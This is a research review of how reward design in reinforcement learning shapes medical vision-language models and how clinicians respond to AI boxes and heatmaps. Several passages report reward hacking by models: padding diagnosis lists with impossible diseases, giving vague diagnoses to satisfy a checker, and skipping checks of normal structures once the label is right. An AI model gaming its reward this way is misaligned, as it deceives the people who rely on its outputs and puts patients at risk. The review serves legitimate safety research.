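Swapping a whole image changes the patient, the scanner and everything else as well as the finding. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) uses editing software to remove only the lesion and fill in the gap. In a control image, the software makes an edit of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact. The main measure is the share of lesion-removed images on which a model declines to report the lesion (by answering "absent" or referring the case) minus the share for control images.

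The subtraction prevents a model from raising its score just by saying "no" more often, as Llama-3 seems to have done in Geigle and colleagues' tests. If a model declines on 50 per cent of erased images and 10 per cent of controls, the difference is 40 percentage points. If training raises these figures to 70 and 30 per cent, the difference is still 40 points.

Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, reported 41 to 62 per cent of the erased lesions as present. Their scores on the main measure ranged from 27 to 47 points. MedScope-4B, a much smaller model that Gurram trained on edited images of this kind, reported 9.6 per cent of the erased lesions as present and scored 76 points.

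Some of the lesions may not have been fully erased. Two trainee physicians who did not know which images had been edited still reported a finding in 54.7 per cent of their readings of erased images. The result is more convincing for colonoscopy, where their readings mostly supported the edits. The leading models reported 45 per cent of erased polyps, and MedScope-4B reported 1 per cent.

Gurram then tried to improve MedScope-4B with twelve further kinds of training or system design, including GRPO. Some made the model more useful overall, but only because it said "absent" or referred cases more often. None made it better at telling an erased lesion from an intact one when the images came from editing software it had not trained on. Gurram attributes the remaining errors to perception, because the model also missed 15 to 20 per cent of real lesions on unedited images. Training on edited images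 therefore seems to have made the answers depend much more on the lesion, while the added reinforcement learning did not. This evidence comes from one researcher's experiments on one model.

MedScope-4B also didn't depend on the image for every finding. On a new set of chest X-rays, it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax. Gurram traced the failure partly to the first stage of training, which included only four images with the condition. After retraining with more cases at every stage, the model found 53 of 100 cases in new patients.

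## Does the reward teach the model to report a normal scan or admit doubt?

A localisation reward compares the model's box with a true one, but a normal scan has no true box. If the model draws a box on a normal scan, the IoU is 0. If it draws none, the IoU is undefined because the overlap and the combined area are both zero. Soft F1 has the same problem. Designers therefore have to decide separately how to reward answers on normal scans. Zhou and colleagues did not have to decide this for UMed-LVLM, because all their training images were abnormal.

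### Half a point for any answer

One published reward, in *MedMO* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), has a rule for scans without a true box. *MedMO* trains the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with three stages of supervised fine-tuning, then a form of GRPO on 300,000 examples. The reward has four parts, including one for the correct label and one for the boxes.

For the boxes, a program pairs predicted and true boxes one to one, as soft F1 does, and gives each pair a score:

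$$s = \frac{5 \times (1 - D) + 2 \times \frac{\text{GIoU} + 1}{2}}{7}$$

$D$ is the sum of the differences between the four coordinates, divided by twice the image's diagonal. Generalised IoU (GIoU) is the IoU minus the fraction of the smallest rectangle around both boxes that neither box covers. It runs from −1 to 1, so it can rank boxes that miss the target completely. The reward is the sum of the pairs' scores divided by the number of true boxes.

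This is a generous scale. The near miss from the first section, with an IoU of 0.39, earns 0.83. A box of the right size and height but 700 pixels to the side, over the other lung, earns 0.31. (Both figures follow the supplement in estimating the size of the image from the far edges of the true box.)

The formula allows a penalty for extra boxes, but the penalty is zero by default. Extra boxes on an abnormal scan therefore don't normally lower the reward, and one of them may fit better than the first.

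When an image has no true box, Deria and colleagues set the box reward at 0.5, which they call neutral, whatever the model draws. A response that leaves a healthy chest unmarked earns the same as one that draws three boxes on it. Although 0.5 is more than a box on the wrong lung earns, it doesn't encourage the model to draw boxes on healthy scans. GRPO subtracts the average reward across responses to the same image, so the 0.5 they all receive cancels out.

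Other parts of the reward may discourage false findings on normal scans. The label reward can penalise a false diagnosis, but not a stray box beside a correct "normal". Another part counts tags, but is described without a formula. The main paper describes the last part as a penalty for overlap, while the supplement describes it as a penalty for overlong answers. Only an overlap penalty would discourage surplus boxes. The released code may add a condition that the text omits. The reinforcement learning data came from collections chosen because they included boxes, so this stage of training may have included few normal scans.

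### When it pays to name a disease

The rewards for normal scans matter most when a model is unsure. The following calculation illustrates this with reward values invented for this report.

Suppose a scan shows either one particular disease or nothing abnormal, and the model's probability of disease is $p$. A correct diagnosis earns 1 for the finding plus the IoU of its box, which averages 0.4. A correct "normal" earns 1, and either error earns 0. Naming the disease then earns $1.4p$ on average, and answering "normal" earns $1 - p$. Naming the disease pays more when

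$$1.4p > 1 - p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{1}{2.4} \approx 0.42$$

Without the box reward, the threshold would be 50 per cent. The table shows how the threshold changes with the reward for a normal scan. A missed disease earns 0 throughout.

| Reward | Disease named correctly | Disease named on a normal scan | "Normal" on a normal scan | Naming the disease pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
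| Finding only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Finding and box | 1.4 | 0 | 1 | 42% |
| The same, plus 0.5 on every normal scan | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| The same, plus 0.5 only for no box on a normal scan | 1.4 | 0 | 1.5 | 52% |

A flat bonus such as MedMO's does not change the threshold, because the model receives it whether its answer is right or wrong. A bonus for leaving a normal scan unmarked raises the threshold to $1.5/2.9$, or about 52 per cent.

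The difference between 42 and 50 per cent affects only doubtful scans. If 100 scans each have a 45 per cent chance of disease, the model with the box reward would do best to report disease on all of them, and about 55 of those reports would be false. The model without it would do best to call all 100 normal and would miss about 45 cases.

A doctor might reasonably prefer the false alarms, but this threshold depends on how well the model can box a finding, not on how dangerous the finding is. The threshold is 36 per cent if the average IoU is 0.8 and 48 per cent if it is 0.1. An enlarged heart is easy to box and a thin pneumothorax is hard, so the model would need less evidence to report the enlarged heart, although the pneumothorax may be more urgent. Better localisation would also make the model more likely to report disease on doubtful scans, which is the opposite of what its designers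 hope for.

The calculation assumes that training maximises the average reward. GRPO doesn't quite do this, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. Suppose half the responses in a group name the disease and half say "normal". If every box has an IoU of 0.4, the rewards are 1.4 and 0 on a diseased scan, and 1 and 0 on a normal scan. Both pairs become advantages of +1 and −1. The division therefore removes the effect of the extra 0.4, and the threshold returns to 50 per cent. It also removes the effect of a bonus for an unmarked normal scan. Variation among the IoUs complicates this a little, but the box reward is much less likely to cause false alarms under standard GRPO than under an algorithm that keeps the size of the rewards.

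GRPO does not protect against an unbalanced set of training images. The model learns its probabilities from those images, and if all of them are abnormal, the reward always favours naming a disease and does not teach the model what a normal scan looks like.

### Making "normal" an answer

A reward can score "normal" like any other answer. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) uses a reward that compares the model's list of labels with the correct list. "No Finding" is one of the 14 labels, so the model can earn full marks for correctly reporting a normal film.

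A correct label does not show that the model checked the film. The same study found that, without a further constraint, the model soon learned to cut its reasoning short once its list was right, skipping the airways, bones and other normal structures that a radiologist would work through. A normal film has no lesion for a box to mark, so those observations are the only support for the answer.

When a radiologist's report doesn't mention a pneumothorax, it usually means there isn't one. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) examines systems in which one model describes a film and another uses the description to check statements in a report. The second model must treat any finding missing from the description as either absent or unknown. As the title indicates, that choice changes how much reinforcement learning appears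 to help. If unmentioned findings count as absent, training can reward a model for reporting a structure as normal when it never examined it.

The most direct test would be to count how many normal scans receive a box or a false diagnosis before and after training with a localisation reward. No one seems to have published such a count.

### No credit for declining

The tuberculosis case from Zhou and colleagues shows how doubt affects an IoU score. UMed-LVLM draws a box about 18 per cent of the image's width and 14 per cent of its height, places the lesion in the upper lobe of the lung, and reports signs consistent with pulmonary tuberculosis. Its box has an IoU of 0.46, while GPT-4V scores 0.

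GPT-4V writes that its box covers the whole image, which probably means its method was unsuitable. It reports that it "was unable to localize a specific abnormality" and recommends that a radiologist look at the image. A box around the whole image would overlap the lesion slightly and earn a little more than 0, so GPT-4V's score of 0 probably means it supplied no coordinates.

UMed-LVLM gave the better answer here, because the patient's film did show tuberculosis. But GPT-4V would also have scored 0 if it had confidently boxed the wrong lung. An IoU reward scores an admission of doubt no higher than a confident mistake, and it favours guessing because a guess sometimes scores above 0. On a healthy or badly blurred film, GPT-4V's answer would be the safer one. The published example doesn't show how UMed-LVLM would respond to such a film.

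### Paying for honest confidence

Most of the rewards described so far do not depend on the model's stated confidence. "Definitely tuberculosis" and "tuberculosis, 60 per cent" receive the same reward if the diagnosis and the box are the same. A model trained this way may be well calibrated, but the reward does not encourage calibration.

A proper scoring rule supplies a reason. It scores a stated probability in such a way that the model earns most, on average, by stating the true one. The commonest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, as *RL-ARC* (2026) explains. *VL-Calibration* (2026) gives a reward that combines it with correctness:

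$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model's diagnoses are right on 70 per cent of scans of a certain kind.

| Stated confidence | Reward when right | Reward when wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.43 |
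| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The average reward is highest when the model states its true confidence of 70 per cent. If $q$ is the true chance of being right and $c$ is the stated confidence, the average penalty is $(c - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$, which is smallest when $c = q$. If the reward depended only on correctness, the average would be 0.70 in every row.

Not every reward for confidence produces calibration. Suppose a model that states confidence $c$ earned $c$ for a right answer and lost $c$ for a wrong one. At 70 per cent accuracy, its average reward would be $0.7c - 0.3c = 0.4c$, so the best policy would be to claim certainty every time. *CARE* (2026), a method for medical image questions, rewards high confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones. That description fits both this rule and the Brier score, so whether the reward produces calibration depends on the exact formula.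 *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents its rule as a bet that the model places on its answer, with the largest penalty for a confident error.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, tested a proper scoring rule on chest X-ray reports. They trained MedGemma-4B with GRPO to follow each report with a confidence from 0 to 10, which they then scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their reward is the logarithmic rule

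$$R = \lambda \, [\, s \log c + (1 - s) \log (1 - c) \,]$$

where $s$ is the report's GREEN score and $\lambda$ is a constant. This rule punishes extreme overconfidence harder than the Brier score does. Bani-Harouni and colleagues applied the training only to the words that state the confidence, so that the model couldn't earn more by changing the report.

Training with the reward cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual score, from 0.642 to 0.106. Supervised training on the GREEN scores themselves cut it only to 0.206. On IU X-ray, which was not used in training, the reward cut the error from 0.310 to 0.034. It was not meant to improve the reports, and it didn't. Asking the model to state its confidence lowered their quality slightly, with GREEN at 0.283 for plain reports and 0.252 after training.

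A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. If 42 per cent of a model's sentences are correct and it gives every sentence a confidence of 42 per cent, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help a doctor decide which sentences to check. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore also trained a version that rates each sentence, and kept only the sentences rated above a chosen confidence.

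| Sentences kept | Number | Share supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| Confidence 6 or more | 4,634 | 47.1% |
| Confidence 8 or more | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| Confidence 10 | 53 | 64.2% |

Sentences with higher confidence were better supported. But about a third of the sentences with the highest confidence had no support in the reference report, though some may be true findings that the radiologist left out. Keeping only those sentences cut the GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097, because it removed nearly everything else in the reports. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that a system should flag doubtful sentences for a radiologist rather than delete them.

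In a small test, three raters judged the sentences of 50 reports. The correlation between the model's confidence and their average rating of a report rose from 0.07 to 0.27, which is still too weak for a doctor to rely on the confidence to decide which reports to skip.

### Confidence that follows the image

A model can be calibrated without using the image. If 70 per cent of questions with a certain wording have the answer "yes", it can output "yes" with 70 per cent confidence each time, and its confidence will match its accuracy.

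Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, propose a test for this. They keep the question but swap the image for a real one with a different correct answer, then select the cases where the model was right before the swap and wrong after it. They measure the share of these cases in which confidence fell, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means it always fell, and 0.5 means no consistent response. A stricter version uses only cases where the model gave the same answer both times. For example, it might answer "yes" to "Is there an effusion?" for a film with an effusion and again for a film without one. If its confidence depends on the image, it should be less confident in the second "yes".

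Xie and colleagues also argue against training a model's answers and confidence together. They suggest that joint training can interfere with learning the answers and drive confidence towards 0 or 1. They train two models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, then freeze the models and train small separate networks on their internal states. One network estimates, before the model answers, whether the answer is likely to be correct. The other examines the finished answer and the parts of the image that best match it.

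They report that the confidence the models stated in words after GRPO was only weakly related to whether they were right, and that the separate networks did substantially better. Part of their objection doesn't apply to the work on radiology reports, which trained only the words for confidence. A small network that read that model's internal states came close to the stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.121 against 0.106. Evidently, a model's internal states can contain a useful signal of doubt even when its stated confidence is misleading.

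### Paying for "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to reward the model for declining to answer. In the earlier example, the average reward is $1.4p$ for naming the disease and $1 - p$ for "normal". If the reward for "uncertain, refer to a radiologist" is fixed, the model should decline whenever that reward exceeds both averages.

| Payment for declining | The model does best to decline when the chance of disease is |
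|---|---|
| 0.5 | never |
| 0.6 | between 40% and 43% |
| 0.8 | between 20% and 57% |
| 1.0 | anything up to 71% |

The reward for declining has no effect below about 0.58, because guessing always has a higher expected reward. Just above 0.58, the model declines almost no scans, and at 0.8 it declines a wide range of them, including many that are probably normal. At 1.0 it would refer most healthy patients, because correctly reporting a normal scan gets no more reward than declining. The workable range is therefore narrow, and it shifts with the average IoU.

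Under GRPO, if seven of eight responses are wrong and the eighth declines to answer, the eighth receives an advantage of +2.65, however small the reward for declining. A lone correct answer would receive the same advantage. Early in training, this pushes the model strongly towards declining questions that it can't yet answer, and it may also learn to decline questions that it could have learned to answer.

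In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on medical text questions could choose "I Don't Know". The trained model declined to say what a vaccine vial monitor indicates, on the grounds that the question lacked context. The paper counts this as a success, although one of the listed options was correct. In another example, the model declined even though it had part of the answer.

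A developer can also add abstention after training, without a reward. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) used a version of LLaVA-Med fine-tuned to classify brain tumours, and withheld its answer when its probability for the chosen class was below 0.6 or its probabilities were widely spread. This rule withheld 18 of 1,000 answers, 12 of which were wrong. The error rate was 3.40 per cent for all the answers and 2.24 per cent for those that remained.

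The few cases the rule withheld were well chosen, but 22 of the model's 34 errors passed because the model seemed sure enough, and a confidence threshold can't catch errors like these. Alshamlan describes the result as exploratory because it covers a single pair of thresholds and no record remains of which images were used to choose them.

### More diagnoses, or vaguer ones

Models can also avoid committing to a diagnosis and still be rewarded as if they had answered well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model on pathology cases. It reads a patient's history and a description of the tissue, gives a ranked list of possible diagnoses and requests further tests. A larger language model checks whether the correct diagnosis is on the list.

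Hua and colleagues describe two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, models added rare diseases to every list of diagnoses in case one was right. Some were impossible, such as a disease that the patient's sex ruled out. In the second, models gave diagnoses so broad that the checker accepted them as a match for many different diseases. On a chest film, "lung disease" would cover pneumonia, tuberculosis and cancer.

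The reward is already lower when the model lists more diagnoses. In the first round, a correct diagnosis scores 1 if it is the only one listed, 0.78 if it comes first of two and 0.22 if it comes second. Hua and colleagues still added a penalty of 0.3 for reward hacking. To detect vague answers, they compare each diagnosis with a set of similar but wrong diagnoses from the original case, and penalise any answer that matches most of them.

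A vision-language model could learn both to list guesses and to give vague answers, because neither habit requires an image. UMed-LVLM's accuracy test, for example, would not penalise a list of guesses. Requiring a bounding box would do little to prevent vagueness, because a model could draw a perfect box and label it only "abnormality", which is not a diagnosis.

### Right answers on thin evidence

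Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, tried to make the reward depend on whether the model had gathered evidence. Their model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, conducts simulated consultations drawn from published cases of rare disease. It questions the patient, orders tests, sends images to specialists and ends with a diagnosis or a referral. If $d$ is the credit for a correct diagnosis and $e$ is the share of the available image records for which it obtained a specialist's report, the reward is

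$$R = d \times (0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{e})$$

A fully correct diagnosis receives a reward of 0.10 with no reports, 0.74 with half of them and 1 with all. This resembles a gated reward, but it depends on collecting evidence instead of on the box.

Zhan and colleagues report accuracy on 2,500 cases, then count a diagnosis as a success only if the model also obtained at least half of the test results. They also replaced some images with ones of the wrong type or body part. The safe response was to notice the mismatch and refer the case to a clinician. All figures in the table are percentages.

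| Model | Correct | Correct with half the evidence | Wrong type of image noticed | Wrong body part noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2 | 43.2 | 97.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 37.9 | 25.7 | 95.4 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.3 | 6.6 | 92.9 | 57.0 |
| The same, after SFT | 24.7 | 18.8 | 92.2 | 73.3 |
| TrustMed-RL | 37.1 | 32.5 | 82.2 | 52.6 |

TrustMed-RL's accuracy falls from 37.1 to 32.5 per cent under the stricter count, so the model made about one in eight of its correct diagnoses with less than half of the test evidence. The stricter count slightly overstates the problem, because 48 cases have no test results to obtain and fail automatically. At the model's average accuracy, these cases would account for about 0.7 of the 4.6 points. The fall is smaller than for the other models in the table. After SFT alone, the model lost nearly a quarter of its correct diagnoses under the same rule,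 so reinforcement learning made it both more accurate and more thorough.

A model can obtain a result without using it. Two senior physicians reviewed 200 consultations that had ended in an accepted diagnosis, and rated 83 per cent of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the conclusion. This is encouraging, but the sample contained no wrong diagnoses, where unsupported reasoning is most dangerous.

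In the last two columns, by contrast, performance fell after reinforcement learning. The model noticed 82 per cent of images of the wrong type, down from 92, and 53 per cent of images of the wrong body part, down from 73. It also raised fewer false alarms about correct images, 2.2 per cent compared with 3.9, so it may have become less inclined to question images in general. Zhan and colleagues suspect that their training didn't distinguish enough between the two kinds of mismatch, and they caution that the models were not all given the same altered images.

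## How do clinicians respond to a diagnosis with a box?

Suppose a model reports "right pleural effusion" and draws a box over the base of the right lung. A radiologist can tell almost at a glance whether the box is on the correct side, whether it contains a shadow and whether it covers the whole shadow. This check will catch a misplaced finding, and often an invented one. It won't show whether the shadow is fluid, pneumonia or collapsed lung, because telling them apart may require the patient's history or another view. The box also doesn't help the radiologist find a nodule that the model missed in the other lung.

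*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar limit in software that stages cancer. One type of display let readers verify individual lesions but not the logic the software used to classify them.

The safety argument for boxes assumes that clinicians will make these checks and reject the advice when it fails them.

### Boxes compared with example images

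In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. There were 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of the physicians were residents. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two, assigned at random. Some saw boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the advice, while the others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray.

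| Advice | Measure | With boxes | With example images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Diagnoses that were right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct | Time spent on the advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | Diagnoses that were right | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Wrong | Time spent on the advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance, and there were fewer readings from which to detect a real difference. If the measured differences are accurate, boxes would help overall unless the advice was wrong more than three times in four.

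Whether the advice was correct had the larger effect. The same eight films appeared with correct and wrong advice, and accuracy with boxes was 69 points lower when the advice was wrong. Most physicians given wrong advice reached the wrong diagnosis, even though they could open the full-resolution film at any time. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many would have been wrong anyway.

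One of the eight films was normal, but the advice given for it was a false diagnosis of pneumonia. Only 6 of 28 physicians who saw a box correctly called the film normal, compared with 11 of 28 who saw an example image. Those with a box also spent about half as long on the advice, 16 seconds compared with 30. The difference in accuracy may be chance because there were so few readings, and physicians with boxes did better on another film, where a rib fracture was wrongly labelled a nodule in the advice.

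The researchers also measured "simple trust", roughly how far a physician agreed with the advice divided by the time taken. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians can score higher by accepting wrong advice faster, without making more mistakes, so the result for wrong advice is clearer evidence of faster acceptance than of extra errors.

When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the system reported low confidence, and helped the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. The researchers had drawn tighter boxes for high-confidence advice, so both the stated confidence and the tightness of the box may have contributed to this difference.

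### The same advice with and without a box

A more direct test is to give radiologists identical advice and vary only the box. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Six radiologists took part, but the analysis excludes one who had partly guessed the study's purpose.

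The radiologists read the same films in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then with simulated AI results labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Twelve results were wrong, with four cancers labelled "normal" and eight healthy films labelled "abnormal". The researchers also varied whether the radiologists believed the AI result would stay on file. The table covers only the films with wrong results.

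| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy films sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice did a lot of harm in every session. Boxes seem to have reduced that harm, but the evidence is limited. Five radiologists each read four missed cancers, giving 20 readings, so the fall from 33.0 to 20.7 per cent amounts to two or three readings. The fall in false alarms amounts to about two readings out of 40 and was not statistically significant.

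The fall in missed cancers is also odd, because the simulated system drew boxes only on films it called abnormal, so the four films with missed cancers had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort, which left them more able to search the unmarked ones. A simpler explanation is practice, since the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same films three times.

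When the advice was correct, the radiologists caught more cancers with a box than without one, though here too the order of the sessions may have contributed.

### Heatmaps and altered advice

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 mammogram study with a similar design. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology and his colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps. A heatmap colours the areas that most influenced the model, so it marks a location less precisely than a box. The researchers moved 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, without telling the radiologists.

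When the altered advice appeared before the radiologists had decided, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them. When it appeared after their first decision, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 readings without heatmaps and 31 of 180 with them. The heatmaps helped the least experienced pair most, reducing how often they followed advice shown before they had decided from 41.7 to 20.0 per cent. The most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one case in six.

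Heatmaps therefore seem to have halved the harm. But the session with heatmaps came last, as did the session with boxes in the study by Bernstein and colleagues. The heatmaps may also have made errors easier to spot than they would in practice. If the researchers altered the recommendation and left the heatmap unchanged, the two could conflict, and an alert reader might notice. When a model makes its own mistake, that mistake produces both the heatmap and the diagnosis, so they are more likely to match.

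*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* avoids the problem of session order by comparing separate groups of radiologists. They looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, using AI that either explained its output or did not. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of diseased and healthy X-rays classified correctly, was 83.8 per cent with explanations and 79.1 per cent without. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

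Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4 per cent. If that rate is the share of diseased films caught, the share of healthy films correctly cleared must have risen from about 68 to 77 per cent. The whole gain would then come from fewer false alarms, as one would hope if explanations let radiologists look at the evidence and reject it. This is probably the best evidence that explanations help radiologists check advice, although the result combines cases where the advice was correct with cases where it was incorrect.

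### The parts of the image without a mark

A mark can also make a radiologist pay less attention to everything else. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. When the AI missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, and they looked at these cases less often and for less time. The test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 false negatives and 14 false positives from the AI (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

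More prompts did not save time either. Cases with four or more prompts took 34 seconds to read and those with none took 25, although cases that attract many prompts may be harder. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to come from the same project, reports slightly shorter fixations on the AI's false-positive cases (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56). It links worse performance to false negatives rather than false positives.

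More accurate boxes would not remove this danger, because a clinician may still treat the unmarked part of the film as clear.

Clinicians can over-rely on a suggested diagnosis even when nothing is marked on the image. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category suggested by a simulated system. To build trust, the system gave only correct suggestions for the first ten mammograms. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

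A clinician can read an image correctly and still follow wrong advice from an AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents who had put a breast image in the right category changed the patient's management to match a wrong AI estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases. A box would not have helped them, because they had already read the image correctly.

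### When marks help

Marks work best when a clinician can dismiss a false one quickly. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera that films the bowel, and a doctor searches the video. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* tested software that drew an average of 1,470 boxes per video, of which 63.4 per cent did not match a confirmed lesion. Mean reading time still fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes. In 131 patients with suspected bleeding, the doctors found 98.2 per cent of the relevant lesions with the boxes and 82.8 per cent without them. The doctors had much less searching to do with the boxes, and a box on healthy bowel is probably easy to reject by eye.

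*Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* found a similar pattern in a difficult task. With AI, the readers' sensitivity rose from 74.6 to 90.6 per cent and their specificity fell from 88.8 to 84.0 per cent. The AI's specificity was only 50 per cent, so the readers rejected most of its false alarms. The study compared reading with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much any marks contributed.

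A shadow on a chest film is harder to dismiss, because fluid, infection and overlapping normal structures can look alike. A box there may confirm that something is visible without helping the reader to identify it. Experience helps less than one might hope. Pesapane and colleagues suggest an initial reading without AI as a possible safeguard, but it made little difference in their own results. Wrong advice changed the decision in 33.9 per cent of readings when it followed an initial reading and 36.1 per cent when it came first, although the two rates measure slightly different things.

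Giving clinicians something to compare may work better than highlighting a region. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found mixed results for highlighted regions and more consistent benefits from similar cases or contrasting explanations. In one study with ten participants, showing evidence both for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and made trust more appropriate. A model that draws a box could similarly be asked to list the features inside it that count against its diagnosis.

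None of these studies appears to have used a model trained with a localisation reward. In the experiment with 220 physicians, radiologists drew the boxes, and Bernstein and colleagues also used simulated advice. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (October 2025) used boxes on chest X-rays, but it had three readers and did not evaluate how they behaved when the boxes were false.

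This gap matters because training may change the clues that clinicians rely on. Models without box training often place boxes badly, which gives readers a visible reason for doubt. Rewarding overlap could make the boxes well placed even when the diagnosis is wrong. If clinicians take a well-placed box as a sign of reliability, better localisation could make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. Nobody seems to have tested this on clinicians, but physicians preferred DeepMedix-R1's localised reasoning even though about a quarter of its steps were wrong.

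### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for software that marks possible abnormalities and software that also diagnoses them. Its guidance for marking software, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), recommends testing both detection and localisation. It lists IoU as one scoring method and recommends reporting results at several overlap thresholds where appropriate, so Acc@0.5 alone would not be enough. It also recommends reporting the rate of false marks separately for normal and abnormal patients, which would supply the count of boxes on normal scans that research on localisation rewards lacks.

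These recommendations are not legally binding. A manufacturer may also be able to skip a new study with clinicians if a direct comparison shows that its software marks much the same places as a similar device already on the market and performs better.

For tests of clinicians and software together, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends comparing readers with and without the device on both diseased and normal cases. It suggests several measures, including how accurately readers locate disease. It also recommends randomising the order of readings, which the two studies that ran the marked session last did not do.

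One part is binding because a regulation that the guidance cites, 21 CFR 892.2070, requires manufacturers of certain image analysers to show that the device improves readers' performance. These analysers include software that marks breast cancer on mammograms or nodules on chest X-rays. But a model that draws a box and names the disease would probably belong to a different class, for combined detection and diagnosis, which both guidance documents exclude. The second document's stated scope also includes the detection part of combined systems, so the boundary is unclear. The FDA advises manufacturers of combined devices to contact it about the requirements.

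In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency objected to treating detection and diagnosis devices as interchangeable. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that it also cited variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale.

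In the European Union, AI in medical devices can fall under both the Medical Device Regulation and the high-risk rules of the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the 2026 amendment kept this arrangement. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to another law firm, Cooley. It postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as a table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL sets out. (MedTech Europe, an industry body, gives the same new date but puts the old one in 2026, which was the deadline for standalone high-risk systems.)

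Those duties include risk management, accuracy and human oversight. They apply to high-risk AI in general, and the Act does not require specific tests of boxes, normal scans or readers working with the software. However, its article on oversight requires that the people supervising a system can remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it.
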